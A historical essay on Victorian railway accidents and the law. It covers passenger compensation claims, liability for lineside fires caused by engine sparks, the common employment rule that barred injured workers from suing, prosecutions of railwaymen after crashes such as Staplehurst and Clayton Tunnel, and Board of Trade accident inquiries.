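Claims on this scale gave companies a reason to employ specialists. Davidson (1995) reviews R. W. Kostal's *Law and English Railway Capitalism*, a history of railway lawsuits up to 1875, including the patterns of claims by injured passengers. Kostal described the companies as "hopelessly entangled in legal conflicts" and "beset by lawyers". He traced how they set up their own legal departments, and argued that their demand for legal work helped to modernise the legal profession even while the profession was holding the railways back.

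Companies also needed doctors to examine claimants and give evidence. In 1870 The Spectator described a defence it had heard more than once, in which the company's medical witnesses testified that the plaintiff had been so ill before the crash that he would soon have died anyway. The paper remarked that, by this reasoning, he ought to compensate the company. The companies told a parliamentary committee that frauds against them were common.

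The hardest claims came from passengers with no visible wound. Carpue's surgeon had told the court in 1842 that Carpue's heart and lungs were undamaged but that his "whole nervous system" was shaken, perhaps from fright, and that he would never operate again. In 1866 the London surgeon John Eric Erichsen argued in a series of lectures that such cases had a physical cause: the jolt of a collision could damage the spinal cord without breaking any bone. The patient might walk away from the wreck and only later develop pain, weakness, sleeplessness and memory loss. People called the condition "railway spine", and Erichsen's explanation helped claimants because it made their symptoms a bodily injury.

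The diagnosis was also very hard to disprove. No doctor could see the damage while the patient was alive, and a dishonest passenger could learn the symptoms. Herbert Page, surgeon to the London and North Western Railway, published the main reply in 1883. He thought that in most of these cases the spinal cord was unharmed and that fright had caused the symptoms, which he called nervous shock. He did not dismiss the patients as liars, though he noticed that many of them improved once their claims were settled. Neither man was disinterested, since the companies paid Page and Erichsen's evidence helped passengers making claims. Page's account fits Carpue's case fairly well, but the company could still have owed Carpue damages, because he was a surgeon who could no longer operate and had lost his living whether spinal damage or fright was the cause.

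Parliament tried to keep some compensation disputes out of court. Section 25 of the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* allowed the Board of Trade to appoint an arbitrator to decide what compensation a company should pay for an injury or death, but only if the company and the claimant applied jointly in writing. A passenger who trusted a jury's sympathy would refuse to apply, as would a company that expected a poor claimant to run out of money. Another section let a judge order an examination by a doctor who was not a witness for either side.

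Two years later the companies were back before a select committee of MPs, complaining of excessive verdicts and legal costs. They had some grounds, since one jury had fixed damages by averaging its members' figures. Ten jurors wanted £1,000 and two wanted £500, so the plaintiff got £916. The committee recommended replacing juries with a tribunal that combined legal, engineering and medical knowledge. If Parliament kept juries, the committee proposed limiting damages to £1,000 for a first-class passenger, £500 for second class and £300 for third, and passengers could insure themselves for more.

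Joseph Brown, a barrister who argued for the companies, wanted liability to be unlimited when the directors were at fault and limited when only a servant was. The Spectator answered that this would be poor comfort to the injured, since one passenger might get £100 because a signalman had been careless and another £5,000 because the directors had been careless in choosing him. It was willing to accept limits if, as a Royal Commission had suggested in 1867, the companies became insurers of their passengers and paid for every accident, including those like Readhead's. The companies wanted the limits without the insurance but got neither, and passengers went on suing under the old rules.

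### Sparks

Steam engines threw burning cinders from their chimneys, especially when working hard, and in dry summers these set fire to hay, corn and woodland along the line. Engineers had known this from the start. *Railway Sparks* (Wilde, 2019) describes Brunel telling a House of Lords committee in 1836 that companies often paid the owners of burned haystacks to "keep it quiet". The obvious remedy was a spark arrester, a wire mesh in or over the chimney, but it restricted the draught that kept the fire burning and so weakened the engine.

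The committee thought it too soon to require any particular device. It proposed making companies pay for all fire damage through a quick, cheap procedure, to give them a reason to invent something better. Parliament did not act on the proposal, and the question went to the courts.

A farmer at Burnham who had lost a stack of beans sued the Great Western in 1841, and the judges ruled that he had to prove negligence. At first this was not hard. In 1846, after sparks from a mail train had burned farm buildings, Chief Justice Tindal observed in *Piggot v The Eastern Counties Railway Company* that Parliament had entrusted the company with something "extremely dangerous and unruly" for the company's private advantage. The judges treated the fire itself as evidence of negligence and expected the company to show what precautions it had taken. It had fitted no spark arresters, and it lost. In another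 case, Wilde recounts, the Eastern Counties gave up and paid £137 5s for a field of oats because its barrister could not discredit the only witness, a small boy.

In *Vaughan v Taff Vale Railway* (1858), the judge Baron Bramwell held a railway company liable for a fire even though everyone accepted that its engine had every practicable safeguard. Sparks had burned eight acres of woodland in South Wales, on land where the company had already paid for several earlier fires. The owner's lawyers compared the engine to a tiger, whose keeper must pay for any harm it does. Bramwell reasoned that if engines regularly started fires despite every precaution, running them was itself a blameworthy act.

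In 1860 the appeal court accepted the defence of statutory authority and reversed his decision. The defence went back to an 1832 prosecution over horses that had bolted at the sight of engines on the Stockton and Darlington line. The judges in that case held that Parliament must have accepted the harm that inevitably came with steam engines when it authorised them. Chief Justice Cockburn applied the same reasoning to sparks. He agreed that someone who kept a dangerous thing was normally liable for the damage it did, even without negligence. But if Parliament had authorised its use and the company had taken every precaution, the person whose property burned had no claim.

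Bramwell never accepted this. In another case, in 1862, he used the example of a burned wood to argue that a railway benefited the public only if its gains exceeded its losses. If they did, it could pay for the wood, and if it could not pay, it was doing more harm than good. Cockburn would have replied that Parliament had already weighed the gains against the losses. But Parliament had not said that woodland owners should bear the loss without compensation; the judges inferred that from an Act authorising the engines.

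The defence protected only companies whose Acts authorised steam engines. The Festiniog Railway's 1832 Act did not mention locomotives, so in 1868 the court held the company strictly liable for damage to a haystack and the building around it. The defence also did not cover negligence. The London and South Western Railway lost its case in 1870 after leaving heaps of dry cuttings beside the line for two weeks in a hot summer.

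So the argument shifted to what counted as reasonable care, and the companies gradually did better. In a case against the London and North Western in 1861, the judge told the jury to weigh the danger of fire against the cost and inconvenience of the remedy. The company's engineers swore that modern engines did not need spark arresters, but the jury found for the landowner. In 1866 another jury, applying the same test, accepted that arresters would impair the engines too much and found against the timber merchant who had sued. The companies could call the country's leading locomotive engineers as witnesses, and few claimants could call experts of equal standing.

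In 1893 the House of Lords required a company to use the "best practicable means" of preventing sparks, and accepted a new type of exhaust pipe, designed mainly to save fuel, as sufficient. The company admitted that it had never tested the pipe together with a spark arrester. It did not have to, because the burden of proving negligence was on the owner of the burned flax store, who had no locomotives on which to run the test.

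Strict liability might have led the companies to carry out the test. In 1900 a farmer sued the Great Western after sparks burned six acres of his oats. Two engines had been pulling the train, and witnesses saw sparks only from the one without an extended smokebox, a larger chamber at the front that improved the draught. Mr Justice Day was struck that railways in France and America had widely adopted such devices. He thought stricter liability had led those companies to "protect their own pockets". The farmer won. A year later a claimant with much the same argument lost to the London and South Western, whose engineers told the jury that foreign trains, fuel and gradients were too different to compare.

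The *Railway Fires Act 1905* partly removed the defence of statutory authority against farmers' claims. A company had to pay for damage that its sparks did to crops and farmland, without proof of negligence, on claims of up to £100. The Act did not cover buildings, so a farmer who lost his barn along with his corn still had to prove negligence to recover the loss of the barn. Wilde found that railway interests were well represented in the parliamentary debates and understood how much the existing law favoured them.

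## Why injured railway workers could not sue and were often prosecuted, 1837 to 1880

When a signalman's mistake caused a collision, an injured passenger could sue the company, but the fireman of the same train usually could not. Under the rule of common employment, an employer was not liable to one employee for an injury caused by another's negligence. The first case judges relied on for this rule was about a butcher's van, and they made the rule without an Act of Parliament.

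### Priestley and the load of mutton

On 30 May 1835 Thomas Fowler, a butcher in Market Deeping, Lincolnshire, sent his nineteen-year-old servant Charles Priestley to market with a van full of mutton. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, reconstructs the journey from local newspapers. The four horses could not move the load. The driver told Fowler he ought to be ashamed of sending it, and Fowler called him a damned fool. Priestley stood by and said nothing. Some of Fowler's other men got the van moving. Near Peterborough, Priestley and the driver heard a crack and had an innkeeper inspect the van by lantern light, but he found nothing wrong. About a mile further on, the front axle gave way and four hundredweight of mutton fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh. He spent nineteen weeks at the inn, and his father paid the £50 bill.

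Priestley sued, and in July 1836 a jury took less than half an hour to award him £100. Nobody has found an earlier recorded decision on a servant's claim against his master for an injury at work. Fowler's lawyers then asked the Court of Exchequer to overturn the award, arguing that Priestley's written claim set out no legal duty that a master owed his servant.

Priestley's counsel compared him to a coach passenger whose work took the place of a fare. Lord Abinger, chief judge of the Court of Exchequer, replied that a passenger had no means of knowing how a coach was built or loaded, whereas a servant was on the premises and could find out. In his November 1837 judgment in *Priestley v Fowler*, he dwelt on what would follow if Priestley won. A footman could sue his master because the coachman was drunk or the coach-maker careless, and other servants could sue over a damp bed or a dirty copper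 pan.

Abinger added that a servant could refuse work he thought dangerous, and usually knew the danger at least as well as his master. He also thought that a right to damages would make servants less careful. In his view, servants had a duty to their master to watch each other's conduct, and doing so protected them better than any lawsuit could.

Much of this applied to Priestley, who had heard the driver's warning and travelled in the van anyway. But nobody at the trial had blamed a fellow-servant. The court also did not decide whether a master would be liable for a danger that he knew about and his servant did not.

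### Hutchinson and the railway collision

Thirteen years passed before a reported English case dealt directly with the negligence of fellow-servants. In the meantime, a worker's claim could still succeed. In 1840 a factory owner agreed to pay £100 to Elizabeth Cottrell, whose dress had caught on an unfenced shaft, and another £600 for her lawyer. The reformer Lord Ashley had sponsored her case, but few injured workers had a sponsor who could risk that much money.

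Hutchinson, a labourer on the York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway, was killed when the company train he was riding in ran into another. His widow sued under the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846, and her counsel asked why a servant should have no remedy where a stranger could sue. The company's counsel answered that a servant, unlike a passenger, took on the ordinary risks of his service.

The Exchequer decided for the company in 1850. Baron Alderson held that a master was not in general liable to one servant for the negligence of another, because a workman accepted that risk when he took the job. He allowed an exception if the employer had exposed the man to unreasonable risk by hiring incompetent colleagues. In a companion case, the court rejected a claim over a bricklayer who was killed when his scaffold collapsed, even though the foreman had knowingly used an unsound pole. The employer had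 not supervised the scaffolding himself, and nobody had proved that the foreman was generally unfit.

Alderson thought Hutchinson's case was the same in principle as Priestley's. But unlike Priestley, Hutchinson was sitting in a train and had no better way than a passenger of knowing how other men were running the line. Under the distinction Abinger himself had drawn, Hutchinson was in the passenger's position.

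Legal historians usually date common employment from *Priestley*. Stein argues that it began with *Hutchinson*, since Priestley's lawyers had only tried to establish that a master had to take care of his servant. Many Victorian lawyers also traced the rule to *Hutchinson*. When the House of Lords adopted it in 1858, it cited *Hutchinson* but not *Priestley*, and a leading treatise of 1889 credited Alderson with first formulating it. Chief Baron Pollock, who sat on the court that decided *Hutchinson*, disagreed and always named *Priestley* as the source.

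*Bad Precedent* (Munsell 2025) explains Abinger's 1837 decision by his politics. Abinger came from a Jamaican slave-owning family and feared that democracy threatened property. On Munsell's account, he saw a servant's right to sue as a similar threat and failed to apply the long-standing rule of vicarious liability. Stein seems to be right about what the court decided. But Abinger's remarks about negligent coachmen and watchful servants gave later judges most of the reasoning they needed, so tracing the rule back to him isn't entirely wrong.

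### A pit cage, a manager and a turntable

The House of Lords settled the rule for both England and Scotland in *Bartonshill Coal Company v Reid* and its companion case, *McGuire*. Two Scottish miners, Reid and McGuire, were killed in September 1853 while an engineman, Lindsay, was winding them up a coal pit. Scottish juries found for the widows, awarding McGuire's widow £100 (Casemine, *Bartonshill Coal Company v. Jane McGuire, Widow*).

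In 1858 the Lords reversed the Scottish decisions. They held that carrying miners in the cage was part of getting the coal, so Lindsay and the dead men were fellow-servants in common work. The company would have been liable only if it had employed a man it knew, or should have known, to be incompetent, or had supplied defective machinery, and the widows had proved neither.

The published summary of *Bartonshill Coal Company v Jane McGuire, Widow* also gives the Lord Chancellor's reason for holding masters liable to the public, which was that a servant's act in the course of his duty counted as if his master had ordered it. The company would therefore have been liable if Lindsay's mistake had killed a visitor to the pit, but it was not liable when the mistake killed a miner.

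Hansard records an MP telling the Commons in 1876 that the decision had startled the whole of Scotland. He said the three men had worked for the same employer but had not shared the same risk, because Reid and McGuire could have hurt Lindsay only by going into his engine-house.

In a later Scottish mining case, *Wilson v Merry and Cunninghame*, the Lords extended the rule to managers. The miners' MP Alexander Macdonald, who had spent a large sum on the widow's case, described it to the Commons in 1878 (Hansard). He said the Lords had treated Nish, who the widow said was the manager, as just another workman. They had decided that the real manager was a man who admitted in evidence that he did not know whether there was coal in the pit.

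An employer still had to pay for his own negligence, and in 1861 an injured collier kept a £150 verdict against two mine owners, one of whom ran the pit himself. But a railway board acted through superintendents, inspectors and foremen rather than working the points or inspecting the ladders itself. If these were all fellow-servants of the injured man, he would rarely find any negligence that counted as the company's own.

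In *Morgan v Vale of Neath Railway* (1865), the judges applied the rule to men doing quite different jobs. Morgan, a carpenter employed by the railway, was on a scaffold, working on a shed near the line, when porters carelessly turned an engine on a turntable so that it struck a ladder holding up the scaffold, and he fell. According to *Morgan v The Vale Of Neath Railway Company*, a summary of the appeal, the judges accepted that carpentry and shunting had little in common. But because Morgan's job brought him close to the traffic, they held that carelessness by the men in charge of it was a natural risk of his job, and one to be considered in his wages.

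### Wages, consent and watchfulness

The judges defended the rule by arguing that a worker's wages already paid him for the risk, that he had consented to it, and that workers who could not claim compensation would watch each other. These arguments made some sense in a butcher's shop. To apply them to a railway, suppose a goods train has stopped on the line with its guard in the van at the back. A signalman four miles away gives the next train the all-right signal too soon, and it runs into the van and kills the guard.

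The argument about wages is plausible up to a point, since a job that everyone knows to be dangerous may have to pay more to attract men who have other choices. But for the guard's pay to reflect this particular risk, he would have needed to know how his company's signalmen compared with those of other companies in the hours they worked and the number of trains each one handled. The company knew its signalmen's hours and workload, and a new guard did not. The judges in *Morgan* inferred the extra pay from the nature of the job, without needing evidence that the carpenter had ever received it.

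Higher wages would also have given the company little reason to employ a second signalman. It would have paid the guard the same amount each week whether the signalman was rested or exhausted, unless its accident record became bad enough to put men off working there.

Some judges criticised the argument from consent. The American lawyer Francis Wharton, in *Liability of Master to Servant* (1878), quotes two English judges who objected to the phrase "implied contract". Lord Justice Bramwell called it an unfortunate expression, since neither master nor servant thought about one when the servant was hired. His colleague Brett said that courts could not read a term into a contract unless all reasonable men would have understood both sides to have intended it.

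In his draft report, Robert Lowe, who chaired a Commons committee on the subject in 1876, called the contract a pure fiction of the judges, under which even a platelayer was the fellow-servant of the station-master. Wharton argued that a man taking a job with half a dozen others might perhaps agree to bear the risk of their mistakes after looking them over, but could hardly do so with ten thousand colleagues in a large corporation.

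Chief Justice Cockburn, who had decided the railway sparks case of 1860, relied on the worker's knowledge of the danger rather than on a contract. In *Woodley*, decided on appeal in 1877, a contractor's man was working on a dark curve in a tunnel while trains ran past him. The railway company had stopped posting men to warn of approaching trains, and a train injured him. A jury found the company negligent, but a majority of the appeal judges refused him damages. Cockburn said that the company's conduct was open to "great reprehension" and that a man with a family to feed was tempted to accept such risks. But he reasoned that the man had worked in the tunnel for a fortnight, knew of the danger and could have left.

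This is a stronger argument than the imaginary contract, though it gives little weight to what the man would have lost by leaving. It also doesn't cover the guard. Woodley could see that nobody was posted to warn him, but the guard did not know that a signalman four miles away was about to make a mistake.

Abinger's point about watchfulness is the hardest to apply to a railway. Men in a track gang could see each other working and tell a careless mate to stop, so a right to damages might conceivably have made a few of them less vigilant. A guard could not see the signalman, had not chosen him and might never have met him. Only the signalman's superiors could check on him or shorten his hours, and their company owed the guard's widow nothing if the signalman's mistake killed her husband.

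Passengers' claims still gave the company a reason to prevent collisions. Common employment probably harmed safety most in goods yards and on the track, where accidents usually injured only the company's own men.

Bramwell had sided with landowners against the railway companies over damage from engine sparks, yet *Compassion Without Compensation* (Raw, 2013) identifies him as the judge who did most to stop injured employees recovering damages. The two positions are consistent if a worker had accepted the risk of the railway along with his wages and a woodland owner had never agreed to bear it. But that again raises the question of what the worker had really agreed to.

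Most of Lowe's committee rejected his conclusion. They wanted to keep the rule for men who worked together, but thought the judges had taken it too far by applying it to contractors' men. They also recommended that if an employer handed his duties to a manager, the manager's negligence should count as the employer's own. Parliament did not change the law until 1880.

### Arrest without a warrant

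A signalman who caused a guard's death could go to prison for it. Section 13 of the Railway Regulation Act 1840 allowed a company's officers to seize an engine driver, guard, porter or other servant without a warrant and take him before a magistrate. They could do this if he was drunk on duty, broke any company rule, obstructed a train, or through negligence endangered or could have endangered somebody. The magistrate could send him to prison for up to two months, with or without hard labour, or fine him up to £10. In more serious cases, the magistrate could commit him to quarter sessions, a higher local court that could imprison him for two years. The Railway Regulation Act 1842 extended these penalties to waggon drivers, contractors' men and workers repairing the line.

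A company could therefore write a rule, and its own officers could arrest a man for breaking it, even if nobody had been hurt. The maximum fine was almost ten weeks' pay for the foreman of the track gang at Staplehurst, who earned a guinea a week.

In 1852 a goods train was leaving a siding at Redhill, in Surrey, when an express from Brighton ran into it. Most of the passengers were hurt, and one woman broke her leg. The police arrested the goods driver, the guard and the pointsman, who appeared before the local magistrates the next day. According to Dickens Journals Online, an archive of the magazines edited by Charles Dickens, the men said the company had not put enough staff at the station. The magistrates seemed to believe them, but thought the understaffing had no bearing on whether the men had been negligent. They gave all three the maximum sentence of two months with hard labour.

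That year a station-master at King's Norton, on the Midland Railway, received a lighter penalty. He had altered his signal lamps so that they gave hardly any light, and an express had run into a goods train there. The magistrates found that the main cause was the company's decision to send the goods train out two hours late, with a passenger train due to follow it, and they reduced his fine to 50 shillings. The report mentions no penalty for whoever sent the goods train out.

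Prosecutions may have made some men more careful, as the Board of Trade believed in 1842. But neither the Redhill men nor the King's Norton station-master could have hired more staff or changed the timetable.

### Manslaughter: Staplehurst and Abergele

A worker could be charged with manslaughter if somebody died. On 9 June 1865 Henry Benge, a foreman of platelayers on the South Eastern Railway, was replacing timbers on a bridge near Staplehurst, in Kent. The boat train from Folkestone ran at a different time each day to meet ships that depended on the tide. Benge read Saturday's time instead of Friday's and thought he had two hours to spare. His men had taken up 42 feet of rail when the train came at about 50 miles an hour. Captain Rich, who investigated for the Board of Trade, reported ten people killed and forty injured.

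John Wiles, the flagman, should have been able to prevent the crash despite Benge's mistake. The Charles Dickens Page's *Charles Dickens, Henry Benge, and the Great Staplehurst Railway Crash* gives his side. The company's rules required a signalman at least 1,000 yards from the gap, with explosive fog signals on the rails. Wiles was only about half that distance away because he had counted ten telegraph poles, and the poles there stood unusually close together. He had stopped several slow ballast trains from the same place in earlier weeks. He put down no fog signals because, he said, he had orders to use them only in fog. The train needed at least 700 yards to stop and had less than 500.

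Prosecutors charged Benge and his inspector, Joseph Gallimore, with manslaughter. The jury acquitted Gallimore and convicted Benge, but the jurors said the company should not have put a mere labourer in charge of taking up rails. The judge agreed and praised Benge's steady character, but sentenced him to nine months, with hard labour according to KentOnline. Benge served six. The company also dismissed the engine driver. Benge never worked on a railway again and died in the county lunatic hospital in 1905.

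In August 1868, at Abergele in North Wales, trucks of petroleum broke away from a goods train and ran down a slope into the Irish mail, killing thirty-three people. The coroner's jury accused the two brakesmen, Richard Williams and Robert Jones, of manslaughter. The Spectator protested that the collision would have happened about two minutes later even if they had done everything correctly. But two weeks later it reported new evidence that the danger signals had been set properly and that the mail could have stopped in time if the trucks had stayed where they were.

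The brakesmen's conduct therefore mattered more than the paper first suggested. Even so, the trial jury acquitted them. The London and North Western Railway drew heavy criticism over the accident, according to History Ireland's *The Abergele mail train disaster, 1868*. A jury had also acquitted the railwayman tried for manslaughter after the Clayton tunnel collision of 1861.

These cases are too few to give a conviction rate, but they fit a pattern. Magistrates could punish any breach of the rules that put people in danger, and at Redhill they did so within a day. To convict of manslaughter, a jury had to find that one man's negligence was bad enough to be criminal, and jurors who heard about his hours, orders and pay were often unwilling to convict.

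### Why directors stayed out of the dock

The Spectator thought the Staplehurst prosecution was useless for improving railway companies. It considered the case against both men strong, but wrote that boards "would offer a platelayer per diem to Moloch", the god of human sacrifice, if that would satisfy the public. It argued that companies would not give clear orders and enforce them until directors suffered personally.

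The law made it very difficult to prosecute directors. The Acts of 1840 and 1842 punished people who ran trains or repaired the line, and directors did neither. In a manslaughter case, the prosecution had to connect a death to one person's gross negligence, but a decision to save money on staff might be years old and was usually made by a committee. The company's rule book also helped the board, because it was often easy to find a rule that the man on the spot had broken. The company itself could not be tried for manslaughter, since English law did not yet accept that a corporation could commit it.

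Coroners' juries met the same obstacle in other industries. After an explosion killed 52 men and boys at the Warren Vale colliery in Yorkshire in December 1851, the jury condemned the loose way the pit was run but said it did not have enough evidence for a verdict of manslaughter "against any particular person".

That same winter, another jury came close to naming a railway board. At Alnwick, in Northumberland, it considered the death of Patrick Moreton in a collision on the York, Newcastle and Berwick line, whose company had defeated Hutchinson's widow. According to Dickens Journals Online, the jury found the directors and managers guilty of "great blame and culpable neglect". They had sent out an enormous cattle train just ahead of a passenger train, and had put one unqualified guard in charge of a train 250 yards long.

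When the company's superintendent produced the printed instructions to show that management was careful, the jurors took it as an attempt to throw the blame "on an unfortunate guard". They wanted the company to employ somebody to check every day that train crews had proper signals. The verdict did not use the word manslaughter, so it sent nobody to trial. Before September 1846 the jurors could at least have set a deodand.

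## How government inspectors investigated accidents, 1840 to 1880

The Board of Trade's inspectors could investigate a collision that had hurt nobody, whereas a coroner's jury met only if somebody had died, and a magistrate sat only if somebody had broken a rule. The inspectors wanted to know what had made the collision possible. For thirty years they worked without a clear legal right to question witnesses.

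As army engineers, most of the inspectors knew about bridges and earthworks, and they owed nothing to the railway companies. William Yolland, one of the most persistent, had spent about sixteen years making maps for the Ordnance Survey before he became an inspector in the 1850s. The companies' friends in Parliament thought little of this training. According to Hansard, an MP complained in March 1865 that the Board of Trade sent out inspectors "who had never assisted in the making of a single mile" and set them over men with experience. Thomas Milner Gibson, the Board's President, replied that the inspectors were skilled and disinterested. By then Captain Henry Tyler had been investigating accidents for at least nine years, which had probably taught him more about how railways failed than any one company's engineer could know.

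### An inquiry from the accident to the published report

An inquiry began when a company reported an accident and the Board decided to look into it. On 2 August 1856 an express ran into the back of a goods train outside Rhyl station, in North Wales, slightly injuring two women. The Board sent Tyler his instructions on 5 August, and he signed his report on the 14th. Nobody had died, so there was no inquest, and no other outsider investigated the accident.

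The Board of Trade's *Accidents Appertaining to the Management* reprints Tyler's report. Tyler asked why the goods train was standing on the main line when the express was due, and why no signal protected it. He took accounts from the station-master and the train crew, and found that the rear van had stood 285 yards outside the station signal, where the signal could not protect it. There was room in a siding, but the brakesman in charge had not used it. His eighteen-year-old assistant should have gone back along the line with a flag, but was greasing axle-boxes because every porter was busy with a late passenger train.

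Tyler thought it fair to blame both of them, but he also reported problems with the timetable and signals. The timetable ran the goods train so close ahead of the express that people had often seen it leaving one end of the station as the express came in at the other. Rhyl also had no distant signal, which is placed well before a station to give drivers time to stop. The station-master had written to the superintendent on 1 June to ask for one, describing a near miss the night before. Tyler copied the whole letter into his report.

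The inspector then sent his report to the Board, which forwarded it to the company. The covering letters hardly varied. The Board's secretary sent Yolland's report on a collision at Atherstone "for the careful consideration of the directors", ten weeks after the accident. Tyler's report on an engine that exploded in May 1864 took two months, and Rich's on the Staplehurst derailment took thirteen days. Milner Gibson told the Commons that sending the report to the company gave it a chance to answer the inspector and take precautions. The Board then laid the report before Parliament, the only way it could publish it.

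If the directors ignored an inspector's advice, nothing further happened. Tyler had reported on the same railway about three months before the Rhyl collision. A goods train had left Conway for Bangor, fourteen and a quarter miles away, at twenty miles an hour, and a mail train had followed seventeen minutes later at forty. At those speeds the mail would catch up after eleven and a third miles. It did so a little further on, and an assistant brakesman died under the wheels. The company's rules required an interval of only five minutes, so staff had more than complied with them. Tyler advised the company either to work the line by telegraph, with only one train between any two stations, or to set intervals that allowed for different speeds. In his report on Rhyl he wrote that he could "only repeat the remarks" he had made before.

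Other inspectors met the same difficulty. In a report printed in 1861, Yolland noted that a company regularly ran its engines backwards, with the tender in front, and could continue "until some accident results from it".

The inspectors had little more power over witnesses than over directors, since neither of the early Acts obliged a driver or a manager to answer them. Captain Douglas Galton, an engineer officer in the Railway Department, wrote in the Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 that the Board could order an inspection of the scene, but that anything more was "on sufferance". Even so, Milner Gibson said in 1865 that no company had ever refused information. A refusal would have looked like an admission of fault, and the inspector could have reported it.

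### Galton's count of causes

In the same report, Galton added up what the inspectors had found since 1853. Most accidents had more than one cause, so one collision can appear in several columns of his figures.

| Year | Accidents investigated | Servants' negligence a cause | Servants' negligence the only cause | Chance a cause | Chance the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 76 | 28 | not given | 16 | 5 |
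| 1854 | 85 | 36 | 3 | 21 | 16 |
| 1855 | 94 | 36 | 16 (main cause) | 22 | 10 |
| 1856 | 71 | 27 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Over the four years, the negligence of what Galton called inferior servants played a part in 127 of 326 accidents, or 39 per cent. In the last three years, it was the only or main cause of 25 out of 250. Galton attributed most of the rest to defective arrangements, which managers could have changed. In 1856, missing or inadequate signals contributed to fifteen accidents, too little braking power to seven, and a lack of clocks or watches to four.

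He did not think negligence and management were separate causes. What people called a servant's negligence was often a breach of the rules that managers had long tolerated, or a habit that had grown up because there was no rule. Nobody objected until there was an accident. After a collision at Welwyn, for example, a fireman said that he and his driver usually passed the caution signal at 35 or 40 miles an hour. The inspector, Lieutenant-Colonel Wynne, found that drivers everywhere ignored caution signals. At York, the night shunter usually sent goods trains off as soon as they were ready, without waiting for their scheduled time, and one of them was involved in a collision that killed two passengers at Church Fenton.

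Some of the men a magistrate could have convicted had never had a fair chance of doing the job properly. A pointsman in Manchester turned a passenger train onto the wrong line in the dark because nobody had shown him his duties. The driver of an express that left the rails near Nantyderry, in Monmouthshire, could neither read nor write, so he could not use the rule book the company had given him. The company had put him on the engine because it was short of competent drivers.

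The percentages are only rough, because the Board chose which accidents to investigate and classifying a cause as chance, negligence or management took judgement. The same report's figures for railway servants are very different. Galton attributed 112 of the 142 deaths in 1856 to the men's own misconduct or want of caution, though for most of them he had only the companies' word. Twelve of the 112 died between buffers or under the wheels while coupling or uncoupling moving vehicles. Elsewhere in the report, Galton called the British system of coupling defective and a frequent cause of such accidents. If an inspector had gone to every goods yard where a man died, some of those deaths would probably have been attributed to management.

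Galton opposed laws prescribing what equipment companies used, but he wanted better inquiries into accidents. He argued that a serious accident was itself evidence of mismanagement, and that managers were unlikely to expose their own mistakes. Coroners did not understand railways and investigated only fatal accidents, though others were just as instructive. He proposed that a competent and impartial officer should investigate every important accident in public and publish his report quickly. Shareholders would then learn what their managers had done. Servants would escape punishment when the management was at fault, and would be more certain to be punished when they deserved it. Galton also doubted that publicity would cost the companies much in damages, since juries could hardly treat them worse than they already did.

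### Clayton Tunnel, 1861

On Sunday 25 August 1861 three trains left Brighton for London within about seven minutes. An excursion from Portsmouth, running late, went first, followed by an excursion from Brighton and then the ordinary train. The company's rules required five minutes between trains, but the gaps were about three minutes and four. Five miles out, the line entered Clayton Tunnel, which is more than a mile long. There the company kept trains apart by telegraph instead of by time. Two signalmen, Killick at the south end and Brown at the north, told each other when a train had gone in and when it had come out.

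Tyler worked out what happened next in *1861 Clayton Tunnel*. Killick's signal should have turned itself to danger as the Portsmouth train passed, but it stuck at "all right". Killick either did not notice or noticed too late, and the Brighton excursion came past the signal at speed. Killick ran out with a red flag. The driver, Scott, saw it as he entered the tunnel, stopped inside, and began to back out.

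Killick did not know that Scott had stopped. He telegraphed Brown to ask whether the train was out. Brown thought he meant the Portsmouth train, which had left the tunnel some minutes earlier, and answered yes. So Killick waved the ordinary train on with a white flag, which then meant all clear. It collided with the Brighton excursion about 200 yards inside the tunnel. The engine climbed over the rear carriages and hit the tunnel roof. Of the 589 passengers on the two trains, 23 died and 176 were injured.

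The signalmen's stories conflicted. Brown said that Killick had asked his question only after the crash, when the answer could do no harm. Tyler mostly believed Killick, because a passenger had seen the white flag and a guard had seen the signal go to danger behind the Brighton excursion. He reasoned that Killick was unlikely to have cleared that signal again unless Brown had given him a mistaken answer.

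The coroner's inquest at Brighton lasted nine days. The jury returned a verdict of manslaughter against Charles Legg, the assistant station-master, for sending off the trains too close together. Legg had plainly broken a printed rule. The jury did not find either signalman negligent. The Spectator's *Collision on the Brighton Railway* described late sittings and absurd questions that drew derisive laughter, whereas Tyler, who attended, called the coroner's investigation able and careful. A fortnight later The Spectator welcomed the verdict because it would force a full legal inquiry on oath. But it thought Legg, and the signalman whom another jury had accused over the Kentish Town collision, were scapegoats of "a system which postpones security to profit".

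The prosecution failed at Lewes Assizes, and nobody was criminally punished for the 23 deaths. SREMG, a railway enthusiasts' site, records that the jury threw out the indictment, which would mean Legg never stood trial. In other accounts, a trial jury acquitted him.

Tyler judged Legg's part differently. The signalman in the station yard had stopped insisting on more than three minutes between trains, so Legg had done only what he often did. The traffic manager believed his staff kept to five minutes, and nobody had told him otherwise. Tyler also thought the short gaps were most dangerous on the winding line before the tunnel, where a train might break down out of sight. Legg could reasonably have expected the telegraph to protect the trains once they were inside.

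Tyler thought the main cause was the way the company worked the line, and he listed three faults. First, the telegraph's single needle served both tracks and hung upright when idle, so the signalmen had to remember whether a train was in the tunnel. If each track had had its own needle, Brown could have pinned one over to "line blocked" as a reminder until the Brighton excursion came out, and Killick could not have used that needle to ask an ambiguous question. Second, neither the station nor the signalmen kept a book of train times, which would have helped Brown remember the trains and shown the traffic manager what was happening at Brighton. Third, the company separated trains by time on the open line, although it already used the block system on about twenty miles at the London end. Tyler ranked Brown's mistake and Killick's haste as secondary causes that followed from these faults.

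Both signalmen were working a 24-hour shift, twice as long as Tyler thought safe. The traffic manager had intended them to work 18 hours on alternate Sundays, when they swapped day and night duty, but the two men had agreed to extend this to 24 so that each could have a whole day at home. Tyler blamed the company for making them work such a long shift to get a day off, when it could have employed relief men. But he did not list the hours as a cause, because the men had only just come on duty. The long shift probably did little to cause the collision, though it is one of the best-known facts about Clayton.

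An injured passenger did not need to prove which of these explanations was right. The collision of two of the company's trains was enough evidence of negligence for a jury, and the company was liable whether the careless man was Legg, Killick or Brown. The guard at the front of the Brighton excursion, whom Tyler described as nearly killed, was in a far weaker position because all three men were his fellow-servants. His best hope was to prove that the company itself had supplied a defective system, as Tyler concluded it had.

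The damages may not have been ruinous, since awards depended on income and The Spectator was writing about passengers who went to Brighton and back for half a crown. The Spectator blamed the crash on the number of excursion trains the company squeezed between its regular ones.

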